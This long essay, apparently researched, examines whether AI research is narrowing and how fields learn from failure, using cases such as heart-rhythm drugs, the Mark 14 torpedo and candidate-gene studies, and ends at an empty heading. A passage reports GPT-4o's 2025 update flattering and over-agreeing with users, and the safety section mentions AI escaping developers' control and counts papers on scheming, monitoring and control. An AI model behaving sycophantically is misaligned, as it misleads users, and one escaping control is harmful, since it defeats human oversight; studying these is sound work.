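Klinger and colleagues sorted about 110,000 AI papers from the preprint website arXiv by topic, using the words in their abstracts, to see whether the field was narrowing. The OECD's summary of their findings, *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, reports that the diversity of topics grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to fall in the mid-2010s. More than half of the papers appeared after that, which means far more people were publishing on a range of topics that had stopped growing.

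Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers, even after adjusting for how many papers each organisation produced. Companies concentrated on the latest methods in language and computer vision, on the infrastructure for very large models, and on uses such as search and advertising. They did less work on health and on AI's effects on society. MIT, Stanford and some other leading universities, which often work with these companies, also covered fewer topics than their size would suggest. Research at smaller universities was more varied.

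A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that large models are appealing because an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable, but with more data and computing "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

Diversity can fall without researchers abandoning the alternatives. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on neural networks and 100 on other methods. Two papers picked at random would be about different kinds of method half the time. If the number of papers on neural networks rises to 900 while the number on other methods stays at 100, this happens only 18% of the time.

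Koch and Peterson found a similar pattern in their estimates of publication rates for different methods from 1993 to 2018. Research on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began growing rapidly in 2013, while work on its rivals stayed flat. They treat the rivals' flat output as a decline because the whole field was growing quickly. But an approach may need only a certain number of researchers to survive. In the example with ten groups, three groups were enough to develop B nearly as far as it could go, and they would have been just as useful in a field of a hundred groups. A small share does more damage if students can't find supervisors or nobody makes suitable chips as a result.

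The measurements stop in 2018 and 2020, so they don't cover the boom that followed ChatGPT. They also leave out unpublished company research. The OECD essay concedes that concentration might have made research more efficient by sparing researchers from dead ends.

### What neglect cost neural networks

Neural networks are a good test of these arguments because the field neglected them for a long time before concentrating on them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a simple kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

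No choice of weights lets a perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 and "no" otherwise. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t can't be below 0. When only one input is 1, the answer should be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

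A network with an extra layer can easily detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit in the middle layer detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the output is "yes" only when the first unit is active and the second is not. The mathematical objection therefore applied only to the simplest networks, but people still needed a practical way to train the extra layers. Backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, gave them one. It became widely known in 1986 through work by David Rumelhart and his colleagues. Koch and Peterson say that neural networks had been dead as a research subject until this revival.

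Some of this delay was probably avoidable. Koch and Peterson describe backpropagation as a rediscovery, and if more people had been working on neural networks in the 1970s, they might have noticed it sooner. But they would still have had very slow computers and hardly any data.

Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, then lost popularity to methods that were easier to train. Networks took repeated attempts and much adjustment to get working, ordinary processors were slow, and custom chips were too expensive. Support vector machines, which became popular in the mid-1990s, performed well and had mathematical guarantees. Researchers who switched to them were responding to real advantages, and many scientists still use such methods when a large neural network would be impractical.

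The main obstacles disappeared only in the late 2000s. In 2007, Ng's group showed what graphics chips could do. From 2008, ImageNet's creators paid large numbers of online workers to label pictures, which had previously been too expensive on that scale. AlexNet, in effect a much larger version of a network from 1989, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Anyone who rejected the older network in 1995 because it was slow and no more accurate than its rivals may have judged it correctly. For about five years, researchers had the tools to show what large networks could do but mostly worked on something else.

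That estimate may be too generous to the field, because researchers also influence which tools exist. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1990s, somebody might have built a large set of labelled pictures earlier or found a more efficient way to do the calculations. Hooker argues that poor hardware can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and fewer people then have a reason to ask for better hardware. Nobody can tell how many years this delayed the field, but the delay would have been longer if Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others had not continued to work on neural networks while the approach was unpopular. Because they did, the field had experts ready when the chips and data arrived.

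### The case for concentration

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook them. The speech recognition contests of the 1980s fit his argument, since a statistical model trained on recordings beat a system of rules. Sutton's lesson is that if computing keeps getting cheaper, researchers should concentrate on methods that improve with more of it.

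In a speech accepting an award at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy, complaining that nobody understood why it worked. LeCun defended this kind of research. He replied that sticking with a method because it has a theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

AI systems have since produced major results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it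 the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, a start-up's research system running another Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Leading models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

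Many critics expected much less. The OECD essay lists a limited ability to generalise beyond the training data among deep learning's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with proofs of two long-open conjectures. François Chollet, a well-known deep-learning researcher, told Koch and Peterson that the field had been getting diminishing returns for years and that spending $10 billion to train a model might make it only 20% better. He expected researchers would eventually have to explore new things, and to some extent they did. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which builds on large neural networks but involves more than making them larger.

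Concentration can be the right choice when progress is slower and later groups add nearly as much as earlier ones. In the original worked example, three groups can leave A and reduce its chance of success by only half a percentage point, because the first few groups contribute most of that chance. Suppose instead that 0.9 replaces 0.5 in both formulas. With all ten groups on A, the chance that something works is 52%. With seven on A and three on B, it is 48%. A single group that moved from A to B would expect 0.040 units of credit instead of 0.052, so competition keeps everyone on A, which is now also best for the community.

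Large models seem closer to this second version, at least for companies that can afford them, because extra computing has continued to make them better. A university group with a few processors can add almost nothing to the training of the largest models, so the field loses little if the group works on an alternative. But the group may not be able to show that the alternative works at full size, in which case it would need a company willing to test it.

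The success of neural networks disproves the claim that they could never do such things, but it is weaker evidence about what other approaches might have done. If all ten groups choose A and it works, nobody learns whether B would have worked too, perhaps more cheaply. Since 2012, no rival has had anything close to the money, chips and people that neural networks have had. But DARPA spent heavily on earlier rivals based on logic and rules from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the results were disappointing even for the computers of the time. That is a reason to expect less from returning to those methods, but not from methods that nobody has tried at scale. Sutton's argument also supports these untried methods if they are general and improve with computing.

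Success by the field's main standard can also leave other questions unanswered. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well, but Koch and Peterson say it has brought biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds. The shape may be all a company needs to design a drug, but a biologist who wants to explain folding still needs another kind of research, which may be harder to fund now that the prediction problem looks solved.

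Some of the best-known successes of neural networks also depended on older traditions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves. Lean comes from research on formal logic, and without something like it, mathematicians could not have checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day. Few people in either tradition could have known how useful their work would be to neural networks. If everyone had moved to neural networks as soon as they looked promising, some of these tools might not have been ready.

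More money for all AI research may do little to sustain such alternatives. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Bryan and Lemus in which companies race towards quick results and neglect work that would be worth more later. A subsidy for all research intensifies the race, because the quickest results still pay best. A funder who wants alternatives has to reserve money for them and decide in advance what counts as an alternative and how long to wait for it.

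## Why untested ideas last for decades in some fields

A funder who pays for an unpopular approach needs feedback from failure, meaning that if the approach doesn't work in use, the people who could drop it find out.

To correct a whole field, failure has to happen often and show soon. People must be able to trace its cause, and those who hear of it must be able to act and gain by acting. A baker who tries a cheaper flour works under much the same conditions. She bakes every day, so a bad flour spoils many loaves, and she sees them within hours. If she changed nothing else, she knows the flour is to blame. She can go back to the old one, and she will lose customers if she doesn't. When a field lacks any of these conditions, capable people can go on using a bad idea for years.

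### Heart drugs and deaths that looked natural

Holman and Bruner based their model of company funding on drugs for irregular heartbeats, but doctors also had other reasons to trust these drugs. In the 1970s, doctors learned that lignocaine, a local anaesthetic, suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often come before an early death after a heart attack. It seemed obvious that similar drugs would save lives. Doctors learned little about the drugs when a patient died, because heart attack patients often die anyway.

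Doctors saw some of the harm. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed 65 American medical centres, and 98% of respondents reported having patients whose heartbeat had become more irregular on these drugs. But no doctor could tell from their own patients whether the drugs killed more people than they saved.

In 1980, the British cardiologist John Hampton had a warning that a heart drug called lorcainide might kill patients. He described it in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an article for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of testing treatments. His team gave either lorcainide or a placebo to 95 people who had just had heart attacks. The drug suppressed serious irregular heartbeats, as the team had hoped, but nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect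 on survival, a result this bad for it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Hampton's team attributed the deaths to chance. About 10% of all the patients had died, as they expected, and they saw no pattern in the causes. They had planned to measure heartbeats, and under the rules of good trials they had to treat any other difference only as an idea for a further study. This rule is sensible, since anyone who compares enough outcomes will find a large difference somewhere by chance. But nobody did the further study. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. They published the results in 1993, after adding the words "publication bias" to the title.

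A 1983 review of the existing trials had already found no sign that heart rhythm drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Two new drugs of this kind, flecainide and encainide, still came on the market in 1986 and 1987. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an American cardiologist recalls that advertisements in medical journals played down the danger. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers.

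The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government's heart institute sponsored, finally tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its doctors first gave the drugs to everyone who joined and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, which was the usual measure of whether the drugs worked. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 people had qualified for this second step, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

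The trial's safety board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final totals after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
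| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A doctor with 21 such patients would have lost 1.8 of them on average if she prescribed the drugs and 0.7 if she didn't, a difference she could not have noticed. The CAST researchers went on testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part of the trial too in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 others.

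Once a trial, CAST, had traced the deaths to the drugs, doctors acted quickly. Sales of these drugs fell by 75%, according to Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. Doctors may even have gone too far, as *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they stopped giving flecainide to people with other heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied.

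Researchers disagree about how many people the drugs killed. Testing Treatments cites an estimate of tens of thousands of Americans a year in the late 1980s. Anderson and colleagues reply that the American death rate from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even as sales of the new drugs rose and fell. They say this rules out even 6,000 extra deaths a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the same risk as CAST's patients, the drugs would have killed nearly 10,000 of them in ten months, so many users probably had less dangerous conditions. But the new drugs mainly replaced older ones of the same general type. If the older drugs were just as harmful, the switch would not have changed the national death rate.

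### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarine crews in the Second World War could easily see that their torpedoes failed. Their standard torpedo, the Mark 14, had a magnetic exploder to set it off beneath a ship's keel, where the hull had no armour, and a contact exploder for hits on the side.

In 1931 the US Navy set aside $143,000 to develop the Mark 14 torpedo. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so ten live shots would have used up most of the budget. Engineers instead tested it with dummy warheads and recovered it afterwards. The Navy offered an old destroyer as a target but forbade live warheads. It also wanted the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for torpedoes, to pay for refloating the ship if it sank, and the bureau declined the offer. Since 1923, a single naval station at Newport, Rhode Island, had designed, built and tested all the country's torpedoes, so no rival had a reason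 to check its results.

The Mark 14 went to war with three major faults that proper tests would probably have exposed.

| Fault | How it got through testing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It ran about ten feet too deep | Dummy warheads were lighter than real ones, and the device that recorded depth had the same misplaced sensor as the torpedo | Crews corrected the depth setting in 1942, and the Navy moved the sensor in late 1943 |
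| The magnetic exploder went off too early | Newport reported this in 1939, but the repairs were inadequate | The Pacific Fleet switched it off in June 1943 |
| The contact exploder jammed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely | Nobody fired a live torpedo at a target at full speed | New exploders arrived in September 1943 |

On 24 December 1941, less than three weeks after the United States entered the war, Commander Tyrell Jacobs of the submarine *Sargo* fired eight torpedoes at two ships without result. After more failures, he broke radio silence to question whether the torpedoes worked. The bureau sent an expert, who found nothing wrong with the crew's maintenance or procedures but blamed them anyway. While testing one of the torpedoes, the expert had set its gyroscope backwards, and the submarine's torpedo officer had to correct it.

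In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, had a crew set a torpedo to run at ten feet and fire it through a net. It cut the net at 25 feet. By then, submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat, worth some $8 million. The bureau admitted the fault on 1 August.

The depth problem had been hiding other faults, but Lockwood thought that fixing it had solved everything, because running too deep could also explain why the magnetic exploder hadn't worked. Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded just before they reached the target. Through the periscope this looked like a hit, but the ship sailed on. Crews could see that the contact exploder was also faulty only after the Navy switched off the magnetic one. In July 1943, Lawrence Daspit of the *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese ship, moved to a perfect firing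 position 875 yards away, and fired nine torpedoes squarely into its side, none of which exploded.

Officers in Hawaii then dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto a hard surface 90 feet below, so that they landed at the torpedo's full speed, and 70% of the exploders failed. At that rate, if the Navy had fired three test shots before the war, using $30,000 worth of torpedoes, the chance that all three would have exploded is 0.3³, or less than 3%.

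The failures were frequent and obvious, but the crews who saw them could not redesign the torpedoes. The bureau could, but only by admitting a mistake. Ralph Christie, who had worked on the magnetic exploder, later commanded submarines outside the Pacific Fleet's authority, and he insisted on using it until a new superior overruled him at the end of 1943. Some captains secretly disabled the exploder and falsified their reports to hide it. This may have saved their attacks, but it deprived the bureau of accurate information. Captains thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's figure was 2%.

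The Mark 14 torpedo's faults went unfixed through ten years of peace and 21 months of war, although a few simple tests were enough to find them. Crews do make mistakes, so it was plausible to blame them for the failures. Torpedoes were also scarce, and each one used in a test left a commander with one fewer to fire at the enemy. After the repairs, the Mark 14 became reliable and stayed in service for almost 40 years.

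### Candidate genes for depression

A wrong claim about which genes cause depression can go unnoticed for much longer than a torpedo that fails to explode. Hardly any patient's treatment depended on such claims, so nobody got visibly worse when they were wrong. That left other researchers to find the errors, and their studies were too small to do so.

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the variation in who gets depression. In the 1990s, searching whole genomes was too expensive, so researchers tested "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant. Their favourite was a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Some studies linked it to depression and others didn't. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that one version of the gene made people more vulnerable to depression after stressful events.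 By 2018, more than 8,000 publications had cited their paper.

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) explains why small studies were almost bound to mislead. In the largest recent search, the single variant with the strongest effect raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Half of the studies of candidate genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009 had 345 people or fewer.

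Those figures are enough to work out how a study of 345 people would fare. An 80% chance of detection requires a true effect about 2.8 times as large as the study's standard error, its typical random error. Since that ratio grows with the square root of the number of people, in the small study it would be

2.8 × √(345 / 34,100) = 0.28.

An estimate usually has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. The small study would reach that threshold about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% expected for a gene with no effect. When it did, its estimate would be at least seven times too large. A researcher who read only the significant results would therefore conclude that single genes had substantial effects.

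Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which 96% of new findings were significant but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications also tended to be larger than the successful ones. Yet a failed replication did not force researchers to drop a gene, because a supporter could say that the study had measured depression badly, looked at the wrong variant, or ignored the stress that brings out the gene's effect. Researchers could also base another paper on each of these explanations.

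In a single study, Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They published their main analysis plan in advance. Their data covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. They used several measures of depression, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes, and tested whether the genes' effects depended on childhood abuse, later trauma or poverty. They found no clear evidence that any of the candidate variants was linked to depression, alone or combined with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

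Depression is still partly genetic. Matthew Keller, the senior researcher, says in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that it depends on very many variants, each with a minuscule effect. Most early researchers lacked the technology and samples to discover this, and testing a plausible gene was a reasonable way to start. It is harder to defend how long the work continued after larger studies had failed to support it. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, found that researchers had already tested almost 200 genes, with few robust results.

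Some researchers kept recommending further study of a gene even when their own results went against it. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no link between the six genes and the disorder in a sample from north-western Pakistan, but still recommended studying the same genes in more detail. A laboratory with the equipment and expertise to test a gene can produce another paper quite easily, while a researcher who gives up on the gene has to learn a new method or find collaborators with far more data. This can continue without anyone acting dishonestly, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

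### What aviation does with rare crashes

Airliners crash very rarely, so civil aviation has to learn from a small number of failures. It does this partly by investigating each one in great detail.

In January 1954, a Comet, the first type of jet airliner to carry passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba. Engineers guessed at possible causes and made changes, and Comets flew again in March. In April, another broke up near Naples. The British authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights. The metal failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. Repeated pressure had weakened the cabin far sooner than its designers had expected. A public inquiry published the cause, so rival manufacturers could avoid the same mistake.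 The engineers were willing to destroy an airliner to find the fault, even though it cost far more than a torpedo.

Modern investigators also have flight recorders, which help them distinguish a pilot's error from a fault in the aircraft. In the United States, an independent board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. It doesn't build aircraft, run airlines or write the safety rules, whereas the Newport station tested torpedoes it had designed itself. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if they broke a rule by accident. A submarine captain who reported disabling his exploder had no such protection. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so pilots' reports help make up for the small number of crashes to learn from.

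Pilots and airlines also have strong reasons to act on warnings, because pilots share the risk with their passengers and airlines lose business after a crash. But the system still fails sometimes, especially when acting on a warning would be expensive. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying after one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and a second crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the model.

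### Fields that cannot run the test

Nuclear strategists cannot learn from a series of nuclear wars. Most of them believe that a country can prevent an attack by being able to retaliate. No nuclear war has happened since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, as this theory would predict, but this is weak evidence for the theory. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be 93%. At 1% a year, the chance would still be 46%, so the absence of war is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Over the next hundred years, though, the chance of a nuclear war would be about 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher one.

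Strategists reply that careful reasoning can partly substitute for testing. In the early 1950s, analysts at RAND, an American research institute, used maps and the range of Soviet aircraft to work out that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. Parts of a strategy can also be tested separately, by launching missiles without warheads or running exercises to check whether orders get through. The weak point is usually an assumption about what frightened leaders will do with only a few minutes to decide. Two strategists who make different assumptions about this can both reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

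String theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, has a similar problem. Its most distinctive effects would probably appear only at energies far higher than any existing particle collider can reach. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can still have good reasons to trust the theory, because they have searched hard for an alternative without finding one. He adds that it has explained things its inventors were not trying to explain, and that earlier theories with these virtues later passed experimental tests.

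The failure to find an alternative to a theory is stronger evidence for it when more people have looked. If physicists who work on string theory get most of the jobs in the subject, few others can spend ten years on a rival, so the lack of rivals could reflect hiring as much as the theory's merits. It is better evidence when a theory explains things unexpectedly, because that doesn't depend on how many people are looking for a rival. But a persuasive argument can still be wrong, as it was with the heart drugs, where each step from extra heartbeats to sudden death had seemed obvious. Mathematicians can rely on reasoning because others can check every step of a proof, but strategists and string theorists can't check all their assumptions about the world that way.

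### What a fair sample would need

The heart drugs, the Mark 14 and the candidate genes are well known because they failed. If CAST had found that the drugs saved lives, few people outside cardiology would remember it. These cases can show how a bad idea survives, but not how many untested ideas are bad.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) came closer to a fair sample in *A decade of reversal* by reading every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice, and 146 of those (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed that the practice worked, and the rest were inconclusive.

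The 40% figure can't be applied to established medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to test a practice if they already doubt it, and journals may prefer a surprising result. A later survey, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practices, or 24%. It left out only 19 reversals because later reviews of the evidence had contradicted them, so the choice of journals, years and types of study probably explains more of the difference between the two rates. Reviews had confirmed just over half of the 396 reversals, and most of the others had inconclusive reviews or none.

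The later survey also recorded who paid for the trials that overturned established practices. Companies were the only funders of 9% of them, while 64% received no company money. Companies pay for many trials, but they prefer to test new products. A company whose drug already sells well has little to gain from a trial that could show the drug doesn't work.

Both surveys include only practices that somebody chose to test. To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose ideas before anyone knew whether they worked. She could draw 200 treatments at random from a medical textbook published in 1980, find or arrange a good trial of each, and record how long doctors kept using the ones that failed. She would also need to find ideas that doctors dropped too quickly to get into a textbook, or she would overestimate how long bad ideas last.

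To test whether the conditions for learning from failure matter, raters who don't know the treatments' histories should rate every treatment on conditions such as how soon a failure would show and whether a doctor could trace it to the treatment. Someone who already knows that a bad treatment lasted for twenty years will easily find a condition that was missing. If the treatments that these raters found to have missing conditions had lasted longer, that would be much better evidence than a few famous failures.

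## How much AI research learns from failure in use

How well AI researchers can learn from failure depends a great deal on what their work is for. When an AI model writes faulty code, the programmer often finds out within a minute because a test fails, but a hospital can use a faulty prediction model for years without noticing.

| Type of work | When a failure usually shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
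| Code and computer-checked proofs | Seconds to hours | Anyone who runs the test or the proof checker |
| Consumer products | Days to weeks, if users can notice the fault | Users and the company |
| Prediction in hospitals and science | Months to years | Someone who compares many predictions with outcomes |
| Preventing severe harm from advanced AI | Perhaps not until the harm happens | Hard to say in advance |

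### Code, mathematics and consumer products

A research team can have a model attempt thousands of programming problems overnight and count how many solutions pass the tests. If a new training method doesn't raise the count, the team can drop it the next morning. Mathematical proofs written in Lean can be checked just as quickly. Reinforcement learning has worked so well in programming and mathematics partly because a computer can reward correct answers without waiting for a person to judge them.

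The feedback covers only what the test checks. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole that nobody discovers until an attacker uses it. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

Consumer products get feedback from millions of people, though it can mislead. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company had also started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down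 ratings in training, which may have encouraged the flattery. If the flattery had been subtler, users might have kept giving it good ratings instead of complaining.

### Prediction models in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

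In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. Epic's model raised an alert for 181 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Epic's own figures were 76% to 83%. The company replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the score that triggers an alert would have traded missed cases against false alarms, but it would not have made the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without.

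Doctors had little chance of noticing this on the ward. They usually diagnosed the cases the model missed, and they expect some false alarms from any warning system. The fault became clear only when somebody compared thousands of the model's scores with patients' outcomes. News of the failure did eventually reach Epic, which released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

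Most models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans failed before any hospital used them. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) started with 2,212 studies from the first ten months of 2020. Only 62 passed its quality checks, and none of these described a model fit for use with patients. Some researchers had used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of patients without COVID-19, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Few doctors ever tried these models, so researchers could not learn of the mistake from their use in practice.

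Medical AI has since had much better tests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the failures that matter most to patients, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

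### Data leakage

The children's X-rays are an example of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a misleading link between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link disappears in new cases, so the model's test score is usually too high.

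One way to create a leak is to let test data mix with training data. Suppose a model diagnoses 70% of new patients correctly, but a fifth of the patients in its test also appear in its training data, and it has memorised their diagnoses. Its score will be

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%.

A model can also receive information that gives the answer away. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure from inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. In other cases, the test patients differ from the people the claim is about. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images did not work on another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

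Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews from 17 fields that had uncovered such errors, affecting 294 papers in total. They searched for reports of errors, so the total doesn't measure the share of all papers with leakage. It is probably an undercount, because most of the reviewers read the papers without examining the code. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Some of this growth may reflect more checking. In late 2025, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarker research, still described leakage as a recurring problem.

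Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Leading political science journals had published papers claiming that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every such paper the pair found had a leak. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

Engineers who build products usually guard against leakage by trying the model on a small scale to see whether it works. Contest organisers can keep the test data to themselves, as DARPA did in its speech contests. A political scientist studying civil war has neither defence, because she holds all the data while she builds the model and nobody will put it to use. Wars are also rare, so testing the predictions on new ones could take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask researchers to complete a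 sheet of 21 questions, arguing for each type of leak why their study doesn't have it. This should catch honest mistakes if reviewers read the answers. AI models that can read and rerun code could also make leaks easier to find, but only where researchers share their code and data.

### What safety researchers study

Some AI safety research aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon, or escaping its developers' control and doing enormous damage. No such catastrophe has happened so far, so researchers cannot use the record of past catastrophes to tell a method that prevents them from one that does nothing.

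Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the term should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They point out that safety researchers often use it more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The definition affects how much feedback the field appears to have, because researchers can already measure whether a hiring program rejects qualified women, but not whether a future system would seize power.

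*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts safety papers, in the narrow sense, at ten leading conferences. Their number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Three subjects account for 72% of the 2,182 papers counted.

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as people intend) | 398 |
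| Monitoring | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11 |
| Control (limiting the damage a model could do if it misbehaved) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

The last four subjects, which Silva treats as research on catastrophic risk, add up to 28 papers. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and only 0.8%, or about 17 papers in six years, drew on systems in use.

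These numbers probably understate the work on catastrophic risk. Silva gave each paper a single main subject, so a paper on finding signs of deception inside a model may count as interpretability. The count leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on control and dangerous abilities appears. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. A second model's labels often differed on whether safety was central to a paper, although a human reviewer mostly agreed with the first model's labels.

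The study also draws on Black studies to argue that racism against Black people is a catastrophe, and that the field's definition of safety excludes it. None of the safety papers named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, as Silva acknowledges. Only 4.8% of ethics papers drew on systems in use, so the lack of such evidence is not limited to safety papers.

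Silva found that safety methods can themselves fail. Several papers showed that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers published these results as ethics research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Researchers can still read work by people they don't collaborate with, but evidence that a filter does harm may be slow to reach the people who build filters.

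### What companies publish about their products

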